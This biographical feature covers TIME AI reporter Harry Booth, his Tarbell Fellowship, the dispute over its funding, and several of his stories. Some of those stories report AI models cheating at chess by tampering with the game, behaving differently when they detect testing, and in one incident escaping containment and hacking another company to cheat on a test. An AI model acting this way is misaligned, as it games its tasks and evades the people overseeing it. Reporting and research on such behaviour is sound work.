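# Harry Booth: career and path to covering AI for TIME

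## Booth's background and entry into AI journalism

Harry Booth is a journalist who covers artificial intelligence for the American magazine TIME. Booth worked as a reporter in its London bureau from 2024 until August 2026. That month, TIME made Booth a staff writer and announced plans for Booth to move to San Francisco in January 2027 to cover the AI industry there.

No source that is clearly about this Harry Booth gives a university, a degree or an employer before TIME. In July 2026, TIME's *Harry Booth* author page described Booth only as a reporter in the London bureau. In *My first piece in TIME*, a newsletter post from the end of the first week in the job, Booth mentions group assignments at university and traces an interest in AI to 2015 and an essay by Tim Urban, who runs the blog Wait But Why. Booth doesn't give the essay's title, but it is presumably "The AI Revolution", Urban's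 long account for general readers of how machines might overtake human intelligence and what could follow.

Booth's route to TIME is better documented. The magazine's memo of August 2026 gives only the year he joined, but Booth wrote in that first-week post, "I'm here thanks to the Tarbell Fellowship", a one-year programme that trains journalists to cover AI and then pays for their work in a host newsroom. The fellowship's parent organisation, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, confirms this on its fundraising page, *$200k in 1:1 matched funding to support reporting on AI*, which lists "Harry Booth at Time magazine" among the fellowship's newsroom placements.

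Booth's dates at TIME also fit the 2024 fellowship, which was due to run from March 2024 to March 2025, with training first. Booth's first story for the magazine, written with Tharin Pillay, was a timeline of accusations against OpenAI. It covers events up to June 4, 2024, so Booth probably started around the beginning of that month. A standard nine-month placement would then have ended in about March 2025. Booth spent much of the early part of the placement on TIME100 AI, the magazine's annual list of the 100 people it considers most influential in AI.

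It is less clear what happened after the nine months ended. Posts listed on Booth's newsletter, *Harry's Substack*, suggest that Booth was still writing for TIME in May and June 2025. TIME may have hired Booth by then, or the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, an outside organization with its own aims, may still have been paying for Booth's reporting. Tarbell reports that 42% of its full-time fellowship alumni moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets, and that some of the others took 12-month extensions at their host newsrooms, funded by Tarbell.

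### How the fellowship works

Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022, and the first fellows started in 2023. The Tarbell Fellowship's first call for applications was aimed at early-career journalists "intent on improving the world", and listed global poverty and existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) as examples of worthwhile subjects. By the next round, when Booth joined, the programme had narrowed to emerging technology, particularly AI.

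*Tarbell Fellowship 2024* (Crosson, posting as Cillian_, 2023) gave applicants until November 5, 2023, to submit a CV, short essays on why they were suitable, and one to three writing samples of 500 to 2,000 words. The fellowship estimated that the form would take about an hour and expected many fellows to come from technology journalism, machine-learning research or AI governance. It considered newsroom experience desirable but not essential, and gave more weight to potential. Limited journalism experience would therefore not have ruled Booth out, though nothing shows that Booth's experience was limited.

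In *AI Journalist*, Lynette Bye describes being one of eight fellows chosen from more than 500 candidates in 2024, an acceptance rate below 2%. The Washington Examiner counts seven fellows that year; one may have dropped out, or one of the counts is wrong. The 2023 round was more competitive, with more than 950 applications for seven places. Three of those seven fellows were working at TIME when the 2024 call for applications went out, so the magazine was already a regular host by the time Booth applied.

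Tarbell fellows first took an eight-week remote course, at roughly ten hours a week, on the technical basics of AI and how governments and companies might govern it. The programme also paid for them to spend two weeks in Oxford, with workshops, guest speakers and networking events there and in London. Tarbell then matched each fellow with an outlet for nine months and paid them a stipend during that time, based on their location and personal circumstances.

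Later classes of the Tarbell Fellowship got a longer course, a shorter summit in California and, from 2026, considerably more money. The figures below come from the fellowship's calls for each year, including 2025 and 2026.

| | 2024 (Booth's year) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | March 2024 to March 2025 | June 2025 to June 2026 | June 2026 to May 2027 |
| Course | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
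| Summit | 2 weeks, Oxford | 1 week, San Francisco | 1 week, San Francisco Bay Area |
| Placement | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Stipend | $35,000 to $50,000 | Up to $50,000 | $60,000 to $80,000; $90,000 to $110,000 for senior fellows |
| Extension | None stated | Up to 24 months, if both sides want it | None stated |

The 2026 call added a category for senior fellows, who have at least five years of experience in journalism or AI. The blank entry for extensions in 2024 probably doesn't mean that nobody got one. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, gave $575,000 for the fellowship while Training for Good still ran it, and part of that money let a fellow stay longer.

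Tarbell's calls for applicants also differ in the candidates they describe, which bears on the argument over its independence. In 2024, Tarbell wanted people with "a deep understanding of artificial intelligence", the makings of an exceptional journalist, and open-mindedness, which it defined as wanting the truth of a story even where it conflicts with one's prior beliefs. In 2025, the ideal applicants were people "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". In 2026, they were people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". Someone who believes the risks are overblown could easily fit the 2026 description but could hardly fit the 2025 one.

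Two smaller edits go in the same direction. The 2026 call drops a claim, found in both the 2024 and 2025 calls, that people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI neglect journalism as a career. It also drops the hope, expressed in both earlier calls, that journalists would drive engagement with "safety standards". The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (2025) went up on November 12, 2025, at about the time critics were starting to attack the programme in public. It is unclear whether the criticism prompted the new wording.

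### Funding and the dispute over independence

Tarbell's largest donor is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and manages the giving of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy filed its $575,000 grant under a programme for building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, so at least this donor saw the fellowship as part of its work on risk. Civic Tech Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* entry dates several other gifts to 2024, Booth's year, including gifts from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that warns about the dangers of AI. Several of Tarbell's backers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members rank AI among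 the gravest threats to humanity.

This became a public quarrel in late 2025, after a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI was issuing legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. Semafor's media editor, Max Tani, reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025) that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the story's funding rather than its reporting. Tarbell paid the reporter and was funded in part by the Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the story. NBC then added a disclosure. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor.

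The NBC case is a fairly ordinary conflict of interest, usually remedied by disclosure. The Washington Examiner made a broader charge in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It reviewed articles by the 2025 class and found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent subjects, listing stories on chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, models that mislead their users, alleged bigotry in models, and the energy use of data centres. It also argued that outside money amplifies the fellows' work, since NBC took on its fellow a month before making large layoffs.

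This is weak evidence of slant. The Examiner published no counts and did not compare the fellows' stories with other AI reporters' stories from the same months. Any technology desk in 2025 was covering deepfakes and data centres, and neither is a special concern of effective altruists. The point about layoffs is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If newsrooms are cutting staff and a donor pays for reporters on one subject, that subject will get more coverage than it otherwise would.

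A harsher version of the criticism involves Anthropic, the AI company that has most emphasized safety. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a polemic in the partisan newsletter Dossier, calls Moskovitz a major shareholder in Anthropic and argues that the company wants regulation to protect it from competitors. On this view, Tarbell's main donor has a commercial as well as an ideological interest in the coverage. Tani says only that Open Philanthropy has ties to Anthropic, and notes that fellows have produced stories critical of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

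Tarbell says its donors and staff have no say in what fellows write. Crosson told Semafor that "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and that it was telling for OpenAI to attack the reporting without addressing its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani that fellows work under the host's editors, though none would discuss it on the record. Naina Bajekal, a spokesperson for Coefficient Giving and former executive editor of TIME, said the funder is not involved in coverage decisions. Tani reports no response from TIME itself.

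These replies address interference, of which no critic has produced a case, better than they address selection. A funder that never interferes with a story can still affect coverage by choosing who becomes an AI reporter and what they learn beforehand. Tarbell told the Washington Examiner that its donors have no editorial influence, and it promises on its website to judge applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". That promise is hard to reconcile with a 2025 call whose ideal applicant worries about AI risk. The Center also openly wants to change how newsrooms think. Its fundraising page lists journalists' scepticism about transformative AI among the reasons the press will neglect the subject, and it hopes every major outlet will have a team with a deep understanding of the "societal-scale risks" of advanced AI.

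Editors would also want a reporter on this beat to know the subject well. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, commented on the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's fundraiser that fellows who had interviewed him had read the papers, made fewer factual errors than most journalists and asked critical questions about the limits of the work. Hobbhahn was recommending a $10,000 grant to Tarbell at the time, so he already favoured it, but he was praising the fellows' scepticism towards safety researchers, which is the opposite of what the critics would predict. Tani concludes that the fellows have broken real news, but that editors may want to think twice about reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view when trust in the media is at a record low. Semafor itself took a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing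 any of the fellow's work.

Neither Tani nor the Examiner mentions Booth, and the Examiner's review covered the class after Booth's. Booth applied under the 2024 call, which did not make concern about AI risk a criterion, although it pitched journalism to people who wanted to reduce that risk. Only the disclosure part of the dispute applies to Booth. TIME disclosed the Tarbell Fellowship's support for Tharin Pillay on Pillay's author page. Booth's page had no such disclosure in July 2026, quite possibly because the fellowship had ended by then.

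## Five stories from Booth's years in London

### Musk's attack on Apple, June 2024

Booth's earliest solo story seems to be a news item from June 11, 2024, which followed the OpenAI timeline written with Tharin Pillay. The listing on TIME's *Artificial Intelligence* page goes back to May 22 of that year and has nothing earlier by Booth.

Booth published *'They're Selling You Down the River.' Musk Slams Apple Deal with OpenAI* (2024) the day after Apple announced that it would build ChatGPT into its Siri assistant and its writing and image tools. He reported that Elon Musk had threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies if Apple integrated OpenAI's technology into its operating system. Visitors would have to leave their Apple devices at the door in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals.

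Booth worked from Musk's posts on X and Apple's presentation and published technical material, and quoted no interviews. The news was not exclusive, as Fortune had published Pringle's *Elon Musk says he'll lock iPhones in an electromagnetic cage* (2024) about three and a half hours earlier.

Booth did check what Musk had written. Musk had mocked Apple as not smart enough to make its own AI, and Booth pointed out that Apple's own models ran many of the new features. Apple also promised that its servers would not store customers' data, which volunteer fact-checkers on X had already noted under Musk's post. But Musk's complaint was about handing data to OpenAI, and a promise about Apple's servers doesn't really answer that. Booth also reported, more relevantly, that Apple would ask users before sending anything to ChatGPT.

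The rest of the item covered Musk's history with OpenAI. He co-founded it in 2015, left in 2018, later started a rival company, xAI, and sued OpenAI in March 2024. This history showed readers that Musk was a competitor as well as a critic. He was still disputing the Apple deal in August 2025, when he sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that their alliance gave Apple a reason to push ChatGPT up the App Store's AI rankings. Fortune (2025) noted, however, that apps from DeepSeek and Perplexity had also reached the top since the deal.

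This was a beginner's assignment, quick and based on material anyone could look up. Other reporters wrote the stories that TIME labelled exclusive on its AI page that summer. Booth's next two stories on TIME's list came in the autumn, one on Sam Altman leaving OpenAI's safety committee and one on a survey of what teenagers think about AI.

### Cheating at chess, February 2025

Eight months after the Musk item, Booth had an exclusive on a study by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Palisade gave TIME the study before publishing it on February 19, 2025, and TIME (2025) ran the story as *When AI Thinks It Will Lose, It Sometimes Cheats*. The headline in Booth's newsletter omits "sometimes", though most of the models in the study never cheated without encouragement.

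According to TIME, Palisade had seven language models play Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human or any of the models. It gave each model a scratchpad, a text box to reason in before moving, so the researchers could read its thinking. They ran hundreds of trials per model between January 10 and February 13. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat by tampering with the game in 37% of its trials, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of trials. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers prompted them, and OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini did not hack the game.

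Booth reported several reasons to treat these figures as rough. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's executive director, told TIME that developers change their models without telling users, so the same test might give different results later. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, said early runs with o1-preview had produced higher rates, which the team left out because they later dropped. Volkov also thought the study understated R1's success, because heavy demand had made DeepSeek's service unstable and the researchers could not give R1 as much time to think.

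The researchers suggested that the cheating might come from large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and error. Ladish said that rewarding models for solving hard problems trains them "to be relentless". The study supports this only weakly, because OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini are also reasoning models and did not cheat. Volkov guessed that OpenAI had tightened the guardrails on those two models, but Booth noted that it was unclear whether OpenAI had reduced deceptive behaviour in general or only fixed it for this sort of test.

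The word "cheat" is also somewhat debatable. In one losing game, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly". A person given a computer and the same instruction might ask what was allowed. Still, a system that interprets its instructions as loosely as possible would be a problem in most jobs. This was the main concern the story raised about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

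Booth's outside expert was the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who said researchers had tried and failed to work out how to stop autonomous agents from using harmful methods to reach a goal. OpenAI declined to comment, and Booth summarised its earlier position that better reasoning makes models safer. DeepSeek did not respond. The story would have been stronger with an independent researcher who doubted that we can learn much from chess about agents in ordinary use. Exclusives generally have this weakness because the people who offer the finding also get the first chance to explain it.

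In May 2025 Booth wrote a follow-up on Palisade's finding that OpenAI's o3 cheated "more than any other AI model", although the previous generation, o1 and o3-mini, had produced clean results. The finding made the earlier result look less like a quirk of one old model. The security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced parts of the original story in *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025), and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, filed a copy.

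The placement that brought Booth to TIME was probably near its end by then. Booth had started by rewriting public statements and had become someone a research group would trust with unpublished work.

### The US and the safety report, February 2026

Booth had covered international AI policy since at least February 2025, when he wrote about France's plans for that month's AI Action Summit in Paris. On February 3, 2026, TIME published his story *U.S. Withholds Support From Global AI Safety Report*.

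The second International AI Safety Report had come out that day, shortly before another summit, in Delhi. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, more than 100 experts wrote it under Bengio's leadership, advised by a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. Booth asked the Department of Commerce, which had been listed on the 2025 edition, to explain, but it did not respond.

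Booth called the move largely symbolic, which seems right. The report collects evidence and, according to Inside Privacy, makes no specific policy recommendations, so signing would have committed the US to very little. But by not signing, the country where the leading AI developers are based stepped back from a shared account of the risks.

Booth left open whether Washington objected to the findings or was simply withdrawing from international agreements, as it had from the Paris climate accord and the World Health Organization. Some evidence for the second explanation came on February 20, when the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said at the Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He complained of bureaucracy and centralised control, which are objections to international arrangements rather than to the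 science, though Washington may also have disagreed with the findings.

Most of Booth's article covered those contents. Bengio said that the evidence showed no slowdown in AI's progress, despite a run of headlines about a plateau, and that models were behaving differently when they detected that they were being tested. Booth explained that progress can still feel slow because a model may reach gold-medal standard on olympiad mathematics and yet miscount the letters in a word. The article also quoted Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, dismissing talk of an existential threat as "complete B.S.", whereas the chess story included no comparable dissent.

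Bengio was the main source here and had been the outside expert a year earlier. Booth was relying heavily on one scientist with well-known worries about AI, though as the report's chair Bengio was also the obvious person to ask who had signed it. For Booth's career, the story is more useful as a sign of range, because it required reading a long technical document, explaining it to general readers, and recognizing that the missing signature was the news.

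### Anthropic and the Pentagon, March 2026

Booth's first TIME cover story appeared online on March 11, 2026. Its title on TIME's website is *The Most Disruptive Company in the World*, though Booth calls it "The War for AI". Booth wrote it with Billy Perrigo, a TIME colleague who had covered AI for longer.

The reporting was originally about how Anthropic was using Claude, its AI model, to speed up the research behind Claude's successors. In *Behind my first TIME cover*, Booth describes spending three days inside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in February and interviewing nearly a dozen executives and researchers. Then a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, became public, and Booth and Perrigo began phoning defence officials and people familiar with both sides of the negotiations.

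The dispute was over who decides how the military may use a commercial AI model. Fortune (2026) reported that Pentagon officials insisted Claude be available for "all lawful purposes" while renegotiating Anthropic's terms as part of a deal worth roughly $200 million. Anthropic wanted to prohibit two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk under a rule meant to stop foreign adversaries from harming national security systems. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out because the model was deeply embedded in classified systems, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic promised to sue. Booth wrote that the government had never before applied the designation to an American company.

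TIME published a second piece the same day, *The Pentagon's Side of the Anthropic Battle*, a full transcript of its conversation with Emil Michael. Michael, a former Uber executive, was the undersecretary for research and engineering and had led the negotiations for the Pentagon. He argued publicly that a company can't sell AI to a defence department and then stop it from doing defence work. He also told another interviewer, according to SecurityWeek, "I need someone who's not going to wig out in the middle". He seems to have worried that a supplier might object halfway through an operation. Anthropic argued that the two uses it wanted to exclude were narrow. The two sides could disagree in good faith about whether they were narrow enough for a military customer.

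The transcript mattered because the cover story relied heavily on Anthropic's cooperation. Companies don't usually let reporters in for three days unless they expect to gain something, and Booth publicly thanked an Anthropic employee, Danielle Ghiglieri, for giving "deep access" and not avoiding hard questions. Readers who suspected that the access had softened the story could at least read what the Pentagon's negotiator said at length, not just the quotations the writers chose.

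Booth's post about the cover is also one of the few places where Booth states a view directly. Booth thought that automating AI research could give the first companies to do it a huge lead, and called it "the moment in sci-fi when things start going wrong". Booth also wrote that Claude's role in building the next Claude had profound implications for jobs, safety and who sets the rules.

This story and the Musk item were less than two years apart. Anthropic had let Booth into its offices for days, officials on the other side were taking calls, and TIME put the story on its cover. Booth shared the byline, so the cover isn't evidence that TIME would have assigned Booth such a story alone.

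### The Coxon interview, September 2026

TIME had promoted Booth to staff writer the month before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon announced his resignation on X on September 8, 2026, writing that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Booth's interview with him, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, came out the next day. The Bhutanese, a newspaper in Bhutan, later reprinted it.

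Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who studied mathematics at Cambridge, had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Booth stressed that Coxon had helped build the capabilities he now feared, whereas many of the most prominent researchers to leave AI companies with public warnings had worked on safety.

No single discovery made Coxon leave. He told Booth that AI progress was speeding up and that it was "not under control". As evidence of the speedup, he cited mathematics. Booth's main example was OpenAI's announcement that about 10,000 AI agents, working for 88 hours, had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If AI research sped up in the same way, each generation of models could build the next one faster. As evidence of the lack of control, Coxon cited the Hugging Face incident of that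 summer, when OpenAI's models escaped the systems meant to contain them and hacked another AI company to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Booth had covered that incident in July, and it clearly resembles Palisade's chess games.

Booth also asked whether Coxon regretted the work. "Definitely", Coxon said, but added that the world had looked very different three years earlier. He described colleagues who shared his fears but had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. He said Anthropic's staff debated the risks openly, while OpenAI's were more guarded, partly because OpenAI had more leaks. He wanted the leading companies to agree, at a minimum, not to accelerate recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

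In an Axios interview published about three hours after Booth's, Coxon said he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. Booth's story mentioned that Coxon had joined Anthropic only that year, but it did not include the shares or the admission about safety. Given that admission, as far as Anthropic goes, one should read "neither company is acting responsibly" mainly as a judgement about the race and where it would lead.

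#### How the companies and the public responded

Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment from TIME or the Associated Press. An Anthropic spokesperson later said that the company had long been open about AI's benefits and risks and was building models with strong safeguards, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. That is a weak source for a company's position.

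Anthropic's researchers were much less guarded. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was right, and he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who also works on safety there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Both were speaking for themselves, but their posts made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled newcomer.

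Coxon's post had more than 90 million views within a day and over 150 million by September 10. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Fortune reported in *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

Others were unimpressed. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called it "sanctimonious doomer posting". Coxon told Booth that the word "doomer" made no sense given what the heads of the AI companies had said in public. Booth noted in support that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that some people took Hubinger's reply for a publicity blunder or deliberate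 fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon's unvested shares make the marketing theory less plausible in his case. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained instead that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

The size of the audience is weak evidence of whether Coxon was right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the post with a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg attributed the newer post's reach partly to Americans having since turned against data centres, and partly to an "availability cascade", in which a claim, true or false, comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it.

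The Wall Street Journal had reported Coxon's resignation, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, before TIME covered it. Coxon did not answer the Associated Press, but he talked to Booth within about a day of quitting. By this point Booth could get a quick interview with the person at the centre of the week's biggest AI story. TIME ran the interview under Booth's name alone.

### Lists, executive interviews and the newsletter

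After spending the early months at TIME on TIME100 AI, Booth also contributed to the first TIME100 Philanthropy list in May 2025 and wrote about Scale AI, G42 and DeepL for the magazine's list of influential companies that June. Booth's TIME author page includes interviews with Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales, the investor Hemant Taneja and AT&T's chief executive, John Stankey, as well as features on nuclear fusion, white-collar work and a Brazilian startup that mounts AI cameras outside people's homes. Booth was already writing a personal newsletter in the first week at TIME. The earliest post listed on its front page, from November 10, 2024, is about what Donald Trump's election win meant for AI. Most of the later posts introduce stories written for TIME.

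## Booth's editors, colleagues and present role

Booth's present job dates from August 31, 2026, when TIME's editor in chief, Sam Jacobs, and its executive editor, Alex Altman, sent staff a memo that the magazine also published. The memo, *Growing TIME's AI Coverage* (Jacobs and Altman, 2026), announced "a significant investment" in AI and technology reporting, made up of two senior hires and a bigger job for Booth. Booth became a staff writer and is to move to San Francisco in January 2027 to "anchor our coverage of the world's most important AI hub". There, Booth is to lead beat coverage of the Bay Area's AI boom, covering the frontier labs, the startups, and the hyperscalers (the large cloud companies whose data centres run most AI models). TIME doesn't appear to have changed the plan since.

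None of the other reporters named in the memo is based in California. Two work from London, two from Washington, and one covers Asia. Living in San Francisco should make it easier for Booth to meet people at AI companies without going through a press office. That matters because Booth's biggest story so far, the Anthropic cover, depended on access the company chose to give.

Jacobs and Altman justified the promotion mostly with Booth's work on lists. They called Booth "a force behind" TIME's lists on AI, philanthropy and climate and its Best Inventions coverage, and mentioned only one article, the Anthropic cover. Staff writer is also a fairly modest title, since the other reporters in the memo are correspondents or senior correspondents. Booth is probably the least senior of TIME's main AI reporters, yet TIME is sending him to the city where many of the leading companies are. That shows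 confidence in him, though his willingness to move may also have been a factor.

The new title probably means that TIME now pays Booth's salary. The memo doesn't mention the Tarbell Fellowship, and it announces TIME's own investment, which would be odd if the funding came from outside.

Booth was already writing mostly about AI companies that summer. TIME lists four stories by Booth for July 2026. They covered possible Chinese restrictions on access to the country's most powerful models, a set of safety rankings in which no AI company got an A, the lessons of the Hugging Face incident, and an Anthropic advertising campaign. In the advertising story, which was close to commentary, Booth acknowledged that the campaign had struck many people as tone-deaf but called it more candid than most AI marketing. Booth's interview with Jacob Coxon followed in September, nine days after the memo.

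### Who covers what

Dayana Sarkisova, a senior editor, runs TIME's coverage of AI leaders, their companies and their effect on society. Booth, Perrigo, Chow, Nix and Ganguly work with Sarkisova. Booth had done so before, and after the Anthropic cover thanked Sarkisova and Alex Altman as "my talented editors", along with fact-checkers Leslie Dickstein and Simmone Shah.

Billy Perrigo, a correspondent in London, reports on the AI companies and the people whose work they depend on. According to the introductory issue of *In the Loop*, TIME's AI newsletter, Perrigo was the first to reveal that OpenAI had used low-paid Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic. Andrew Chow, a correspondent in Washington, has covered the burden data centres place on nearby communities.

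Perrigo, the more experienced reporter, shared the byline on Booth's Anthropic cover, and the two soon covered the same story again. Six days after Booth's quick interview with Coxon, Perrigo (2026) wrote a larger cover story, *The AI Tipping Point*, about the growing alarm inside the industry and whether companies and governments could agree to act on it.

Both new recruits are senior correspondents. Naomi Nix joined in Washington on August 17 to cover AI policy, regulation and the technology industry's political influence. She had spent four years covering Meta and other social media companies for The Washington Post, and before that covered tech lobbying for Bloomberg. Manisha Ganguly was due to start in London on November 1, investigating AI and national security. She came from The Guardian, where she led visual forensics. She specialises in open-source intelligence, the piecing together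 of events from public material such as videos and satellite images, and has used it to expose war crimes.

Charlie Campbell covers AI from Asia and reports to a different editor, Gemma Fox. Ayesha Javed led the 2026 edition of the TIME100 AI.

These appointments narrow Booth's subject a little. In London, Booth wrote about whatever came up, including the US refusal to sign an international safety report and a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Nix would now be the obvious person to cover the first of those stories, and Ganguly or Nix much of the second. Booth still covers the companies themselves. The subjects will overlap, though, because a lab's dispute with the government is also a story about the lab, and Booth will be the one living near its staff.

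### How the team grew

TIME had two established reporters on AI before Booth arrived. In February 2023, Perrigo and Chow wrote a cover story, "The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything", about how pressure on companies was shaping the technology. In an editor's letter later that year, Jacobs (2023) described another cover story, for which Perrigo went to Karnataka, in southern India, to interview the head of Karya, a startup trying out a way for the rural poor to benefit from the AI boom.

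Fellows did much of the other work. Will Henshall and Tharin Pillay both covered AI as editorial fellows, Pillay with Tarbell's support. In late 2024, Booth and Pillay covered many of the same topics. Pillay's stories for TIME in those months included one on the tests researchers use to measure what the most advanced models can do, and another on a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the best freely downloadable models were about a year behind the best closed ones.

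According to Tani, TIME had hosted four Tarbell fellows by December 2025. That count may be slightly low, since three of the 2023 class worked there and Booth and Pillay came later. The 2026 memo names neither Henshall nor Pillay, and the two new hires came from national newspapers. Booth seems to be the only fellow from those years who stayed and rose on the AI beat.

In the Loop began in 2025 as Perrigo and Chow's twice-weekly newsletter. They promised to cover the people and events that mattered in AI, and how their sources were using the technology. They also said they would test the views of investors who expect AI to end disease, people who fear catastrophe, and those who think the whole industry is a bubble.

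Jacobs and Alex Altman planned to relaunch the newsletter in a new format within weeks of the memo and to publish it five days a week by the end of 2026, a large increase in output. They said Nix and Ganguly would contribute. They didn't say that Booth would, although a daily briefing on the industry will presumably need material from San Francisco.

The memo also describes TIME's AI events, which were held in Davos, Cannes, New York and San Francisco in 2026, and its plans for a first TIME100 AI Leadership Forum in Washington in 2027. The editors hope to bring together "the world's most influential AI leaders" at further gatherings abroad. Many of those leaders run companies Booth covers, so TIME will be inviting some people as guests while its reporters try to find out what they would rather not disclose. This is awkward but common in business journalism.

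### TIME's commercial ties to AI companies

TIME also has business relationships with companies that Booth covers. In June 2024, at about the time Booth started, it signed a multi-year agreement that gave OpenAI access to its current and archived articles and let TIME use OpenAI's technology to build products. In a letter introducing the 2025 TIME100 AI list, Jacobs (2025) wrote that such partnerships had helped make TIME one of the sources that ChatGPT and similar services cite most. He also announced audio briefings made with Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, and a forthcoming "TIME AI Agent" to let readers explore the magazine's reporting.

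TIME's owner also has a financial interest in AI. Marc Benioff, who heads the software company Salesforce, bought the magazine with his wife, Lynne, for $190 million in 2018. Salesforce sells AI agents to businesses, and its venture capital arm has invested in Anthropic.

TIME has been open about the existence of the partnerships. Jacobs named both OpenAI and Scale AI in the print issue that ranked the industry's most influential people. But he presented the partnerships as good news about how TIME reaches readers, and left readers to work out the possible conflict of interest themselves. A progress report from TIME's chief executive, Jessica Sibley, similarly covered both the company's AI strategy and its journalism, including interviews with OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis (TIME, 2025).

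Meredith, which sold TIME to the Benioffs, said in 2018 that the new owners would not be involved in journalistic decisions. That assurance predates the AI partnerships and doesn't address them. In the 2026 memo, Jacobs and Alex Altman promised "access and accountability, and careful scrutiny of AI's promise and perils", which is more a statement of intent than a safeguard.

The partnership with Scale AI overlaps with Booth's work in one case. Booth wrote about the company for TIME's list of influential companies in June 2025, and the audio briefings launched that summer. There is no evidence that the partnership affected what Booth wrote, or that the OpenAI agreement or Benioff's interests affected any of Booth's other stories.

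#### Advertising to machines

TIME has also started serving ads to AI agents in the hope of raising badly needed revenue, according to a report by the trade publication Digiday cited in *Time Magazine Now Running Ads Meant Specifically to Influence AI Agents* (Tangermann, 2026).

For example, the version of Perrigo's September cover story that TIME prepares for agents opens with a fact sheet about the Project Management Institute, a professional body, before the article begins. It covers the institute's membership, its certificates and the higher salaries that the institute says the certificates bring. TIME labels the fact sheet as sponsored and identifies the institute as its source, but the sponsor presumably hopes that an agent will repeat the claims to a user who never saw the label.

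### Published criticism

Some of the criticism is about TIME's use of AI in its own products. The magazine launched generative AI tools alongside its Person of the Year article in December 2024, calling them "a pivotal step toward charting the future of journalism". *An AI Chatbot Joins Time* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2024) called that description optimistic.

A year later the linguist Emily Bender objected to the chatbot on TIME's website. Tech Policy Lab's *Time's new AI agent undermines journalism, Faculty Associate says* (2025) quotes Bender as saying that an outlet that valued its journalists' work wouldn't offer to present it as "papier-mâché". Bender also complained that readers couldn't close the chat window, which got in the way of the articles. Jacobs reasoned that people who used the agent would spend more time with TIME's journalism. Both could be right, since the agent could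 keep people on the site and still give them a worse version of what reporters wrote.

The day after the Anthropic cover appeared online, the media newsletter Breaker criticized Booth by name in an item headed "About Time for A Disclosure". Breaker argued that the article, which ran to more than 5,000 words, talked up Anthropic while drawing attention to OpenAI's links with the Trump administration and to doubts about ChatGPT's safety. It also said the article had left out "an important detail" about what Booth did before joining TIME, but revealed that detail only to paying subscribers.

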